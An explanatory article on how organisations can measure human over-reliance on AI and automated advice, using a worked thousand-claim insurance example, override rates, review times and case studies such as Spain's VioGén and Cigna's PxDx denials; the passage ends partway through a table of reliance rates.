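# How to measure over-reliance on AI advice, and whether the scores are valid

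## What over-reliance is, and what there is to measure

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is the behaviour of following an AI system's advice, or handing work to it, when one should not. Doctors, loan officers, insurance clerks and programmers now work with systems that recommend a diagnosis, a credit decision, a payment or a piece of code, and a person usually makes the final decision. Having a person decide is of little use if that person no longer judges the advice. Organisations that want to know whether their staff still judge it need something to measure, and the right measure depends on distinctions that people blur when they talk about "trusting the computer".

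AI advice is a recommendation or draft from an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject. Reliance is acting on that advice. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring advice that the person should have followed. It is as harmful as over-reliance when the stakes are the same, but it causes far less alarm.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts two things as over-reliance: accepting output that is wrong, and delegating to a system when one ought not to. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives an example of the first, in which a doctor accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Delegation means leaving a task or a judgement to an AI system. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases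 that did not exist, all generated by a language model (a system that generates text). The lawyers left the research to the model and nobody looked the cases up, so presumably they did not judge each citation separately. Delegation is uncritical when nobody checks whether the result deserves acceptance. If the system is good, uncritical delegation can go on for years without a visible error.

Whether someone over-relied depends on how we read the words "should not have". Suppose an adviser is right 99 times in 100, and a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad always follows it. In the one remaining case, she follows wrong advice. She over-relied if the test is whether that piece of advice was wrong, but not if the test is whether she followed the policy that would give the best decisions on the information she had. Both tests are useful, and they lead to different formulas. Ibrahim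 and colleagues switch to a looser test when they count over-reliance among recorded AI incidents. They include any case where people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Because this test concerns how people work, a person can fail it while getting every answer right.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. It is a disposition that can lead to over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, lists it among the causes, along with complacency. Companies define the term less carefully. For example, one corporate statement in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, describes automation bias as users who "overly trust AI outputs without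 critical analysis", which mixes an attitude, a work habit and a bias. Anyone trying to fix over-reliance needs to separate these, because the same behavior can have different causes. A clerk may follow wrong advice because she overrates the machine, because she has forty files to close by five o'clock, or because a bad decision is easier to defend when the computer recommended it. *Show me the evidence* mentions the wish to escape responsibility as a possible source of over-reliance, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues hold that people typically over-rely without any such intent. Counting how often people follow wrong advice cannot show which explanation is right for a given office.

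### Trust, frequent use and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so asking staff how far they trust a system does not directly measure how they behave. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances permit. Other researchers describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does, but they also distinguish it from behaviour.

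Circumstances also affect whether people rely on advice, so reliance does not always match trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. When AI advice is already on the screen, a shortage of time increases reliance instead. Accepting the advice takes a click and checking it takes twenty minutes, so a hurried clerk follows advice she thinks poorly of. A pharmacist may trust the dosing software and still check every dose, because a mistake could kill someone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank client, who can distrust an adviser but conclude that his advice is still the best option, or generally trust him but decide that he is wrong this time.

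Attitudes are still relevant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' ratings of their advisers mostly matched how much they relied on them. But participants who had worked with an unhelpful assistant, and had received feedback on its answers, rated its reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale and still followed it on 61 per cent of the final trials. In another experiment, which gave no feedback, participants correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had made fewer false statements than the others, but how much they relied on an assistant was unrelated to how good it was.

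In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reports of how much they relied on the system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. Anyone who had only the questionnaires would learn something about the group but be wrong about many of its members. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If the claim held up, that participant presumably followed the advice, and a log of accepted recommendations would not distinguish them from someone who never checked.

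*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes the reverse case, drawing on interviews and on sessions in which students thought aloud. The students complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers, but used AI anyway because social barriers kept them from the human experts they trusted more. Interviews can establish that people behave this way and what reasons they give, but not how common the behavior is.

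Frequency of use is no better a proxy for over-reliance than trust is. A person who verifies every answer can consult an AI system on every file without over-relying on it, while a person who consults it only twice a year over-relies if they copy the result unread. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, describes early experiments by Riley that distinguish frequency of use from over-reliance. Students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting the random drift of a marker, and could hand the sorting to an automated aid. Only 35 per cent used the aid under normal conditions, and 50 per cent under a high workload. These rates suggest caution, but the share who used the aid did not fall when it failed, as it should have. In a later experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

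### Misuse, disuse and the judge-advisor experiments

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they traced commonly to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not cover. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so when staff over-rely on automation, the cause may be how the organisation designed their work.

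Lee and See give examples of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. People do not divide neatly into those who rely too much on automation and those who rely too little. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

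The terms misuse and disuse describe the failures but not how to detect them. The procedure for that came from psychologists who studied advice between people. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced a set-up in which one participant, the "judge", makes a decision and another, the "advisor", offers an opinion. In its usual form, the judge records an initial decision, sees the advice, then records a final decision. AI researchers adopted this sequence, with an AI system as the advisor.

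The method depends on recording the person's initial decision. Suppose a clerk approves a claim, and the AI system has also recommended approval. Without a record of what the clerk thought before seeing the advice, nobody can tell whether she followed it or already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues work this through for decisions that are either right or wrong. The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be either, which makes eight patterns. In four of them, the advice matches the initial decision. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out of their measure of reliance, because nothing observable separates relying on the AI from relying on oneself. In the other four, the advice contradicts the initial decision, so the final decision shows whether the person followed the advice or kept their own view.

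The method assumes that people have an initial judgement to record. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can form their own prediction about each case and consults the AI before deciding, and it describes reliance as hard to conceive of otherwise. But some office staff may have stopped forming their own view, and asking them to write one down makes them resume a step they had dropped. The method may then measure how well they can judge when made to, and make their ordinary practice look better than it is.

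It is also unclear how far laboratory results apply to real workplaces. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, of which 82 per cent included laboratory experiments and 22 per cent included field data. In the typical experiment, participants get advice whether they want it or not, from an anonymous stranger they will never meet again, and they decide alone within minutes. In organisations, the decision maker and the advisor usually know each other, the process may take months, and a mistake can damage reputation or status. AI advice in office work falls somewhere between the two. It often arrives unasked and the decision is quick, as in the laboratory, but the clerk using it has a manager, a caseload and a long history with the system.

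Over-reliance may not be the default. In these experiments with human advisers, *Receiving other people's advice* found that respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and that more knowledgeable respondents discounted the advice more. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar pattern with machines, called "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. A measure that counts only the wrong advice people accept would give them a perfect score.

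### One wrong answer and a lasting habit

Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and "overdependence" as a pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, they can reinforce each other, and both can lead to a loss of skill. A claims clerk who accepts one wrong recommendation has over-relied once. Her colleague is overdependent if he has stopped reading the policy documents because the system reads them for him, and after three years can no longer decide a difficult claim unaided. If the system has been good enough, he may never have accepted a wrong answer.

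Ibrahim and colleagues concede that calculators are worth having even if they make people slower at mental arithmetic, because a calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models are different because they are not yet reliably correct, and because they put at risk the skills people need to notice a model's errors, such as critical reasoning. This argument is plausible but not established. They acknowledge that the known instances of harm or dependence are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of valid ways to measure over-reliance.

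Broader definitions also count the habit as over-reliance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes emotional and material dependence on AI under "overreliance and unsafe use". It describes a gradual erosion of critical judgement that reinforces itself and is very hard to reverse once institutions have settled into it. This erosion may be the larger danger, and no tally of single decisions can detect it. To find it, an organisation has to follow the same people over time or see how they work without the AI.

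### A thousand insurance claims

Suppose an insurer's staff decide 1,000 claims, each with a yes or a no. For each claim, a staff member reads the file and records an initial decision, then sees the AI advice and records a final decision. Afterwards the insurer establishes the right answer for all 1,000 claims, which few real organisations can do. The later calculations use the same figures.

| Initial decision by staff | AI advice | Final decision | Claims |
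|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 725 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (staff switched) | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (staff did not switch) | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (staff switched) | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (staff did not switch) | 30 |
| **All claims** | | | **1,000** |

The table has six rows rather than eight because staff in the example never change an answer that the AI agrees with. Staff alone are right in 80 per cent of cases, the AI alone in 90 per cent, and the final decisions in 87.5 per cent. So staff do better with the advice than without it, but worse than if they had always followed it. These percentages don't show whether staff rely on the AI too much or too little. The rows show that they do both. In 45 claims staff gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and in 55 they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

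Few organisations will ever have such a table for their daily work, so they look for signs that are easier to collect. An indicator is one observable quantity taken as a sign of over-reliance, such as the share of recommendations that a clerk accepts unchanged or the number of seconds she has the file open. A composite score is a single number computed from several indicators. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure, for a stated use. The use matters because a measure can be ambiguous. A short time on the file may mean that the clerk did not look, or that she has handled ten thousand such claims and sees the answer at once. That ambiguity is acceptable when a manager is choosing which files to discuss in training, but not when deciding whom to dismiss. An organisation therefore needs evidence of validity for each use of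 the score, and that evidence comes in several kinds.

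## Turning warning signs into indicators from everyday records

Suspicions of over-reliance usually start as a remark that nobody ever disagrees with the system, or that the clerks just click. Official documents contain such remarks too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, used software that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers "frequently followed" its recommendation. "Frequently" could mean 60 per cent of cases or 99, and neither figure would show whether the officers should have decided differently.

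Suppose a manager at the insurer with the 1,000 claims says that nobody ever disagrees with the system. Her clerks may be approving recommendations without opening the file, reaching a different view and then dropping it, or reading the file and agreeing. An indicator has to distinguish one of these behaviours from the others. For example, a clerk who never opens the file would make decisions that match the advice whether or not it fits the file, and the document log would show most attachments unopened.

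The override rate is the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the AI advice. It should include only recommendations that the clerk was free to change, which excludes claims that the software pays automatically. Overrides are easy to identify when the decision is yes or no, but for amounts the insurer must decide beforehand which differences count, such as a clerk paying €4,150 when the AI proposed €4,200. It also matters whether the insurer computes the rate per clerk or for the whole office. If twenty clerks have equal caseloads, the office's rate is 5 per cent whether each clerk changes one recommendation in twenty or one clerk rejects every recommendation and the others change none.

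Before anyone opens the data, the manager should write down what else could produce the same number and what result would count against her suspicion. Otherwise, almost any result will seem to confirm it. A clerk who does not look at the file may still override the AI now and then, but about as often when its advice is right as when it is wrong. In the claims example, staff overrode 30 of the AI's 100 wrong recommendations (30 per cent) and 55 of its 900 right ones (6.1 per cent). That difference would be very unlikely if they never looked at the files. However, they accepted the other 70 wrong recommendations, so the figures do not show that they look carefully enough. An insurer that does not know the right answers can approximate this check by having experienced staff decide a sample of claims again without seeing the advice.

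### Eight signs and their rival explanations

The same procedure yields an indicator for each of eight common signs. Some of them appear in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The EDPS suggests that institutions count overrides and detected errors, measure reaction times, audit samples of the decision log and periodically test staff without the system. It gives no thresholds and says the checklist is not a formal test of compliance.

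| Sign | Indicator | Data source | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Overrides as a share of the recommendations that staff were free to change | Log of AI advice and final decisions | The advice was right and staff agreed with it |
| Very short reviews | Share of decisions that took less time than opening and reading the key documents | Time stamps and document-access log | The case was simple, or the reviewer very experienced |
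| Reasons copied from the AI | Share of written reasons that repeat the AI's text almost word for word | Case notes set beside the AI output | The AI's reason was correct and the office prefers standard wording |
| Inability to explain a decision | Share of sampled decisions for which the clerk, file in hand, cannot name the deciding facts | Short interviews about recent files | Experts can decide well and explain badly |
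| Fewer escalations | Referrals to a supervisor per 100 cases of similar difficulty | Case-management system | The AI settles questions that used to need a supervisor |
| Wider use without new checks | Share of the task types in which staff use the AI where nobody has tested it | Usage logs and test records | Earlier tests cover the new task well enough |
| Complaints upheld | Upheld complaints per 1,000 decisions that followed the AI advice | Complaints and appeals register | The complaints procedure became easier or better known |
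| Weaker unaided work | Fall in accuracy when staff decide without the AI | Outages and periodic tests | The unaided cases were harder |

Collecting more than one of these indicators helps distinguish over-reliance from other explanations. An experienced clerk who agrees with good advice will rarely override it and will review cases quickly, but she should be able to explain her decisions. If she cannot, over-reliance becomes a more likely explanation.

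### What an override rate depends on

In the claims example, staff reached the same view as the AI in 750 of 1,000 cases before they saw its advice. They disagreed at first in the other 250 and switched to the AI's view in 165 of them, so their final decisions matched the AI's in 915 cases, or 91.5 per cent. A log without the initial decisions would contain only the 91.5 per cent, which could be mistaken for the rate at which staff deferred to the AI.

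Many logs contain even less information. Kaan Esendemir, a software architect who builds AI-assisted workflows for large companies, says in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* that firms usually store the final outcome but do not always record the disagreement as a separate item. A firm that does not record disagreements cannot compute an override rate until it changes its software.

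Even a well-kept override rate depends on the quality of the AI as well as on the people. For decisions with two possible answers it is

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that staff catch, and *r* the share of its right advice that they wrongly reject. The insurer has *e* = 10 per cent, *c* = 30 per cent and *r* = 6.1 per cent, which gives 3 + 5.5 = 8.5 per cent. Now suppose that the supplier improves the AI until it errs in only 2 per cent of cases, while the staff go on exactly as before.

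| In 1,000 claims | AI errs in 10% | AI errs in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff reject | 30 | 6 |
| Right recommendations that staff reject | 55 | 60 |
| All overrides | 85 | 66 |

The override rate falls from 8.5 to 6.6 per cent even though the staff are as vigilant as before, so a manager who watched only that number might wrongly conclude that they had grown complacent. Only 9 per cent of overrides correct an error with the new AI, compared with 35 per cent with the old one, so a quota of overrides would mostly make staff reject more good advice.

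A low override rate can still prove that staff missed errors if the organisation has established the AI's error rate independently. Every error that staff catch is an override, so the share of errors they catch (*c*) cannot exceed the override rate divided by the AI's error rate (*e*). If the insurer's staff had overridden only 2 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations while the AI erred in 10 per cent, they would have missed at least 80 of its 100 errors. A high override rate does not prove that staff catch errors, because staff who rejected 85 right recommendations and no wrong ones would also have a rate of 8.5 per cent.

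A clerk who has handled few cases may have no overrides because the AI made no errors in them. If the AI errs in 2 per cent of cases and its errors fall at random, the chance that *n* recommendations contain no error is 0.98 to the power *n*. For 60 recommendations, that is about 30 per cent. The chance drops below 5 per cent only at 149 recommendations. For an AI that errs in 10 per cent of cases, it does so at 29. An organisation therefore needs a longer record from a more accurate AI before a lack of overrides can suggest over-reliance.

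In the People Managing People article, David Rice proposes picking three workflows, counting the documented overrides over six months and checking what happened after each. He thinks a count of zero most likely means either that no human found a reason to disagree or that staff cannot use their authority to disagree in practice. The exercise takes little effort and is worth doing, but his two explanations leave out disagreement that never takes the form of an override, which is a real possibility in public offices that use such systems.

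### How often Spanish police kept the score

Perhaps the most quoted acceptance rate comes from VioGén, software that police in most of Spain use to assess whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer it again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much police protection she gets. VioGén is a statistical formula, not a learning system, but it raises the same question of whether officers still judge the output.

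*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, says that officers keep the risk level the system assigns in 95 per cent of cases. Later accounts, including the EDPS paper of 2025, present this as a finding of the audit. But the authorities never granted Eticas's request for the original data, and it took the figure from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona. In *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), Zurita Bayona gave his affiliation as an office of the Secretariat of State for Security, the part of the Interior Ministry that created VioGén. He therefore probably had access to the real records, but the figure is not independent of the ministry. It also predates the version of the questionnaire that police adopted in 2019. In 2024 officials again put acceptance at about 95 per cent, in a New York Times report that The Star republished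 as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either the rate has stayed about the same for a decade or people are still repeating the old figure.

Eticas also switches between counting cases and counting officers. It reports in one passage that officers keep the level in 95 per cent of cases, and in another that "95% of police officers" choose not to alter it. If 95 per cent of officers never changed a level, a small minority would be making all the changes, and a police force would want to find out who they were and why they disagreed.

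The rules of the system also affect the count. Eticas states that officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it, so an officer who thinks a level is too high cannot record this, and the case counts as agreement. One court case appears to conflict with this. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), a Spanish court ruled on 30 September 2020 that the Interior Ministry was liable for the poor protection that the Guardia Civil, one of the national police forces, gave a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as negligible without further inquiries. Perhaps the ban on lowering the level came later, or perhaps officers had a way around it. The Star describes what seems to be the same case but attributes the negligible rating to VioGén itself. In the Star's version the officers followed bad advice, whereas in del Pozo Pérez's they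 overrode better advice and made things worse, which an override count would record as a sign of independent judgement.

EDPS says the 95 per cent figure may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also raises doubts about how far officers judge for themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives some support to both readings. It reports that the system performs reasonably well, but also that critics say some officers rely on it blindly. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) adds that the published research on VioGén is fairly positive, though critics object that the evaluators work on the tool with the government.

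The outcome figures do not settle the matter either. According to The Star, about 8 per cent of women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those at low risk, reported further harm. These are not error rates, because some women at low risk will come to harm even if every forecast is sound. The New York Times looked at 98 homicides in judicial reports and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. About 83 per cent of active cases were at the lower levels in 2024, so if the levels were unrelated to danger, around 80 of the 98 victims would be expected there. The comparison is rough, because the homicides are spread over many years, but it suggests that the levels are somewhat related to danger and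 that keeping them is often reasonable.

Individual case files reveal more than acceptance rates. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low in January 2022. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school told the New York Times that nobody had interviewed them, though the school staff had seen signs of trouble. A file review, unlike an acceptance rate, can establish that officers had not gathered the evidence that might have led them to raise the risk level.

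The best hint of uncritical acceptance is a rise in acceptance as workload grows while the software stays the same, because the software's quality cannot explain that rise. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied on the automated level more than before as the pandemic added to their workload. Eticas gives no figures for this, and the mix of cases may also have changed. Any organisation with monthly data could compare acceptance with workload in this way.

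Spanish law requires audits of fully automated public decisions. Citing the 95 per cent figure, Eticas argues that independent audits should also be compulsory for a system whose output officers so rarely alter. European data protection law also distinguishes decisions "based solely on automated processing", and *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, includes in that category any decision without meaningful human intervention. Under that reading, a signature alone is not enough to exclude a decision from the category, and records of what the signatory did become evidence of whether the intervention was meaningful.

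### When staff disagree and no override appears

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Advisers were allowed to change a person's category, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. It also reports that many advisers had too many clients and no clear guidance on when to intervene. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

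AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. An empty override log from a centre with such views would be evidence about its managers and rules, but would not show that the staff believed the tool.

Advisers could also influence the result before the tool produced it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the Polish reform, describes how client counsellors asked unemployed people open questions and then fitted the answers into the software's fixed options. When two options both half fit, the counsellor's choice between them has some influence over the category. Spanish officers have similar influence when they mark each VioGén indicator as present or absent. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger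 may mark a doubtful indicator accordingly, and the log then shows him agreeing with a risk level that already reflects his own judgement. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the inputs with the interview notes, or look for officers whose doubtful answers lean consistently one way.

### Review times and the Cigna denials

Review time, which the log records as the time between two clicks, seems to measure attention more directly than the override rate does. But a clerk may read the file on paper first or leave it open over lunch, so the logged time can be shorter or longer than the actual review. A long time is therefore weak evidence of careful reading, while a time below the physical minimum can be strong evidence that the clerk did not read the file. If nobody can open the medical report and find the diagnosis in under fifteen seconds, a decision made after three seconds was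 not based on the report, unless the clerk had read it earlier.

The clearest dispute over such times involved Cigna, an American health insurer. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a process called PxDx, in which software compared the procedure on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary, and company doctors then signed the denials. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records to report that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described signing batches of 50 denials in ten seconds.

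Caseload totals can support a similar conclusion without relying on the time stamps. According to a Cigna scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months of full-time work is roughly 340 hours, so she could have spent an average of only about ten seconds on each claim, even if she did nothing else. Any organisation can calculate this maximum average time per case without special software by dividing hours worked by cases decided. The EDPS checklist includes a related preventive measure, a maximum workload per shift for the people who supervise a system.

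Cigna disputed the reporting. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) said PxDx is a simple process that speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, using software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process denies nobody care because it runs after treatment. Cigna also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. What the doctors added to the result matters more here than whether matching codes against a list counts as an algorithm.

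The records are strong evidence that the doctors did not review these cases. A doctor cannot read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, and Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the process, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. The times don't show whether the denials were wrong. If the list is medically sound and the bill carries the right codes, reading the record would seldom change the decision, and Muney defended the process as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. The times also don't show that the doctors trusted the software, because the process gave them nothing to judge. The company delegated the decisions to the software when it designed the process, and a measure that ranked the doctors by vigilance would have missed this.

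One patient's case shows that the record could matter. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and patients who appeal are not typical.

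The figures had consequences outside the company. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if the doctors were rubber-stamping the software's output, they would have trouble complying with state law. A lawsuit with similar allegations followed. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that the plaintiffs would probably have difficulty winning, citing Supreme Court decisions that had made class actions harder to bring. A striking average may be enough to start an investigation, but a court would still have much to decide.

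Reviewers may also work quickly because their employer wants them to. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. In a later ProPublica report, republished by the physicians' campaign group PNHP, former medical director Debbie Day described dashboards for other kinds of review that listed four minutes for approving a treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Colleagues told her that they could not do a good job in that time. She alleges, according to a summary in Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*, that speed came to determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent out debt notices. According to EDPS, many employees processed notices without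 proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy. In such offices, short review times reflect pressure to meet targets at least as much as trust in the automated system.

Comparing each person's time on easy and hard cases avoids some of this problem. The insurer can sort claims by difficulty, using the number of documents or the amount at stake, and check whether each clerk spends longer on the hard ones. An expert who sees the answer to a simple claim at once should still slow down when two medical reports contradict each other. A clerk who spends twenty seconds on every claim is probably not reading them. The comparison also works for people who approve the actions of AI agents, as long as somebody can say beforehand which actions deserve a longer look. It fails if the clerk has a fixed hourly quota, because she then has no time to shift from easy claims to hard ones.

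### Reasons, referrals and complaints

Written reasons are more informative than time stamps because their content can be compared with the AI's draft. Software can find every case note that repeats the draft almost word for word. This repetition proves that the clerk used the text, but she may have checked it line by line and found nothing to change. If her note includes a fact from the file that the draft did not contain, such as the date of a phone call to the garage, that is evidence against over-reliance. Copied errors are evidence of over-reliance. For example, if her note repeats a wrong policy number from the draft, she did not check that detail.

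Asking people to explain their decisions provides more evidence but takes more work. An auditor takes a handful of recent files, gives the clerk the documents without the AI's text, and asks which facts decided each case. The interview should take place within days of the decision, because a clerk who cannot answer may have forgotten. A fluent answer is weak evidence that she used her own judgement, because she can use the documents to construct a reason that played no part at the time.

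Such interviews, like any audit of the log, depend on the sample. EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate and says samples should include both positive and negative outcomes. For the insurer that means 100 claims, including about seven of the 70 in which staff shared the AI's error. Seven are enough to show that errors get through and to look for a pattern, but far too few to compare clerks. With twenty clerks and five sampled files each, most clerks would have no such error and a few would have one, largely by luck. EDPS also warns that a sample may miss errors that fall mainly on a small group of people, and suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system reports low confidence.

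A drop in escalations is almost always ambiguous. If clerks referred eight in every 100 claims to a supervisor before the AI arrived and now refer three, the AI may be answering questions that supervisors used to answer, or clerks may have stopped noticing those questions. The insurer can tell these apart by having supervisors review some claims of the kind clerks used to refer, without telling them what the clerk decided. If the supervisors mostly agree with the clerks, the drop is harmless.

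Unlike the other records, an upheld complaint shows that somebody outside the office has reviewed the decision and found a mistake. But complaints cover only the decisions that people choose to challenge. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the appeals register would contain nothing about the other 285,000. People also don't complain when the insurer pays a claim it should have refused. A rise in upheld complaints among decisions that followed the AI is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low number is poor evidence that the decisions are sound.

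Wider use without new checks concerns the organisation more than the individual clerk. Suppose an insurer tests its system on car claims, and a year later the usage logs show that staff also consult it on water damage, where nobody has tested it. In a related checklist item, EDPS advises organisations to reassess their oversight whenever the system changes, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. The indicator is easy to compute, but it shows only where the organisation hasn't checked the advice, not whether that advice is bad.

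Weaker unaided work is the hardest of the eight warning signs to find in everyday records, because people who have the AI seldom work without it. Outages provide some evidence. If clerks decided 90 per cent of claims correctly in an outage two years ago and 85 per cent in a similar outage this year, their unaided skill may have declined. But outages are rare and tend to come with backlogs and irritated customers, and clerks often put difficult files aside until the system returns. A planned test without the AI, using comparable cases, avoids most of these problems.

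## Scoring decisions whose right answer is known

Most of the rival explanations for an everyday indicator depend on whether the advice was right. A clerk who never overrides the AI has done no harm if all its recommendations were correct. An organisation that has established the right answer for a set of cases can score every decision in the set, which removes much of this ambiguity.

Each case needs four entries: the initial decision, the AI advice, the final decision and the right answer. The software should store the initial decision before it displays the advice, because a clerk who enters it afterwards may wrongly remember agreeing with the AI. Whoever establishes the right answer should not see the advice. A senior reviewer who knows that the AI recommended refusal may lean towards refusal, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

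Marking each of the first three entries right or wrong gives the eight patterns already described. *Calibrating Reliance*, a synthesis of clinical studies that Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, writes each pattern as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In 011, the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the person ended up right. Researchers disagree about what to call the patterns. Schemmer and colleagues name only the four in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues name all eight in *Under what influence*, a 2026 study of AI advice to clinicians.

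| Initial, AI, final | Claims | Name in Schemmer and colleagues | Name in Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 725 | (excluded) | Beneficial reliance |
| 110 | 0 | (excluded) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | 30 | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | 45 | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 011 | 120 | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
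| 010 | 55 | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 001 | 0 | (excluded) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | 25 | (excluded) | Detrimental reliance |

"Beneficial over-reliance" is a misleading name, because a clerk who replaces her own wrong answer with the AI's right one has not over-relied in the ordinary sense. Raees and Papangelis compare these two schemes with an older one that ignores the initial decision and counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Of the same 1,000 claims, 70 count as over-reliance under the older scheme and 45 under Schemmer's. Anyone comparing published rates therefore needs to check which patterns the researchers counted.

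### Five rates from the same thousand claims

| Measure | Formula | Claims example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error pass-through rate | (000 + 100) ÷ all wrong advice | 70 of 100 (70%) | How many of the AI's errors get past the staff? |
| Rejection of right advice | (010 + 110) ÷ all right advice | 55 of 900 (6.1%) | How much good advice do staff throw away? |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 011 ÷ (011 + 010) | 120 of 175 (68.6%) | When staff are wrong and the AI is right, how often do they let it correct them? |
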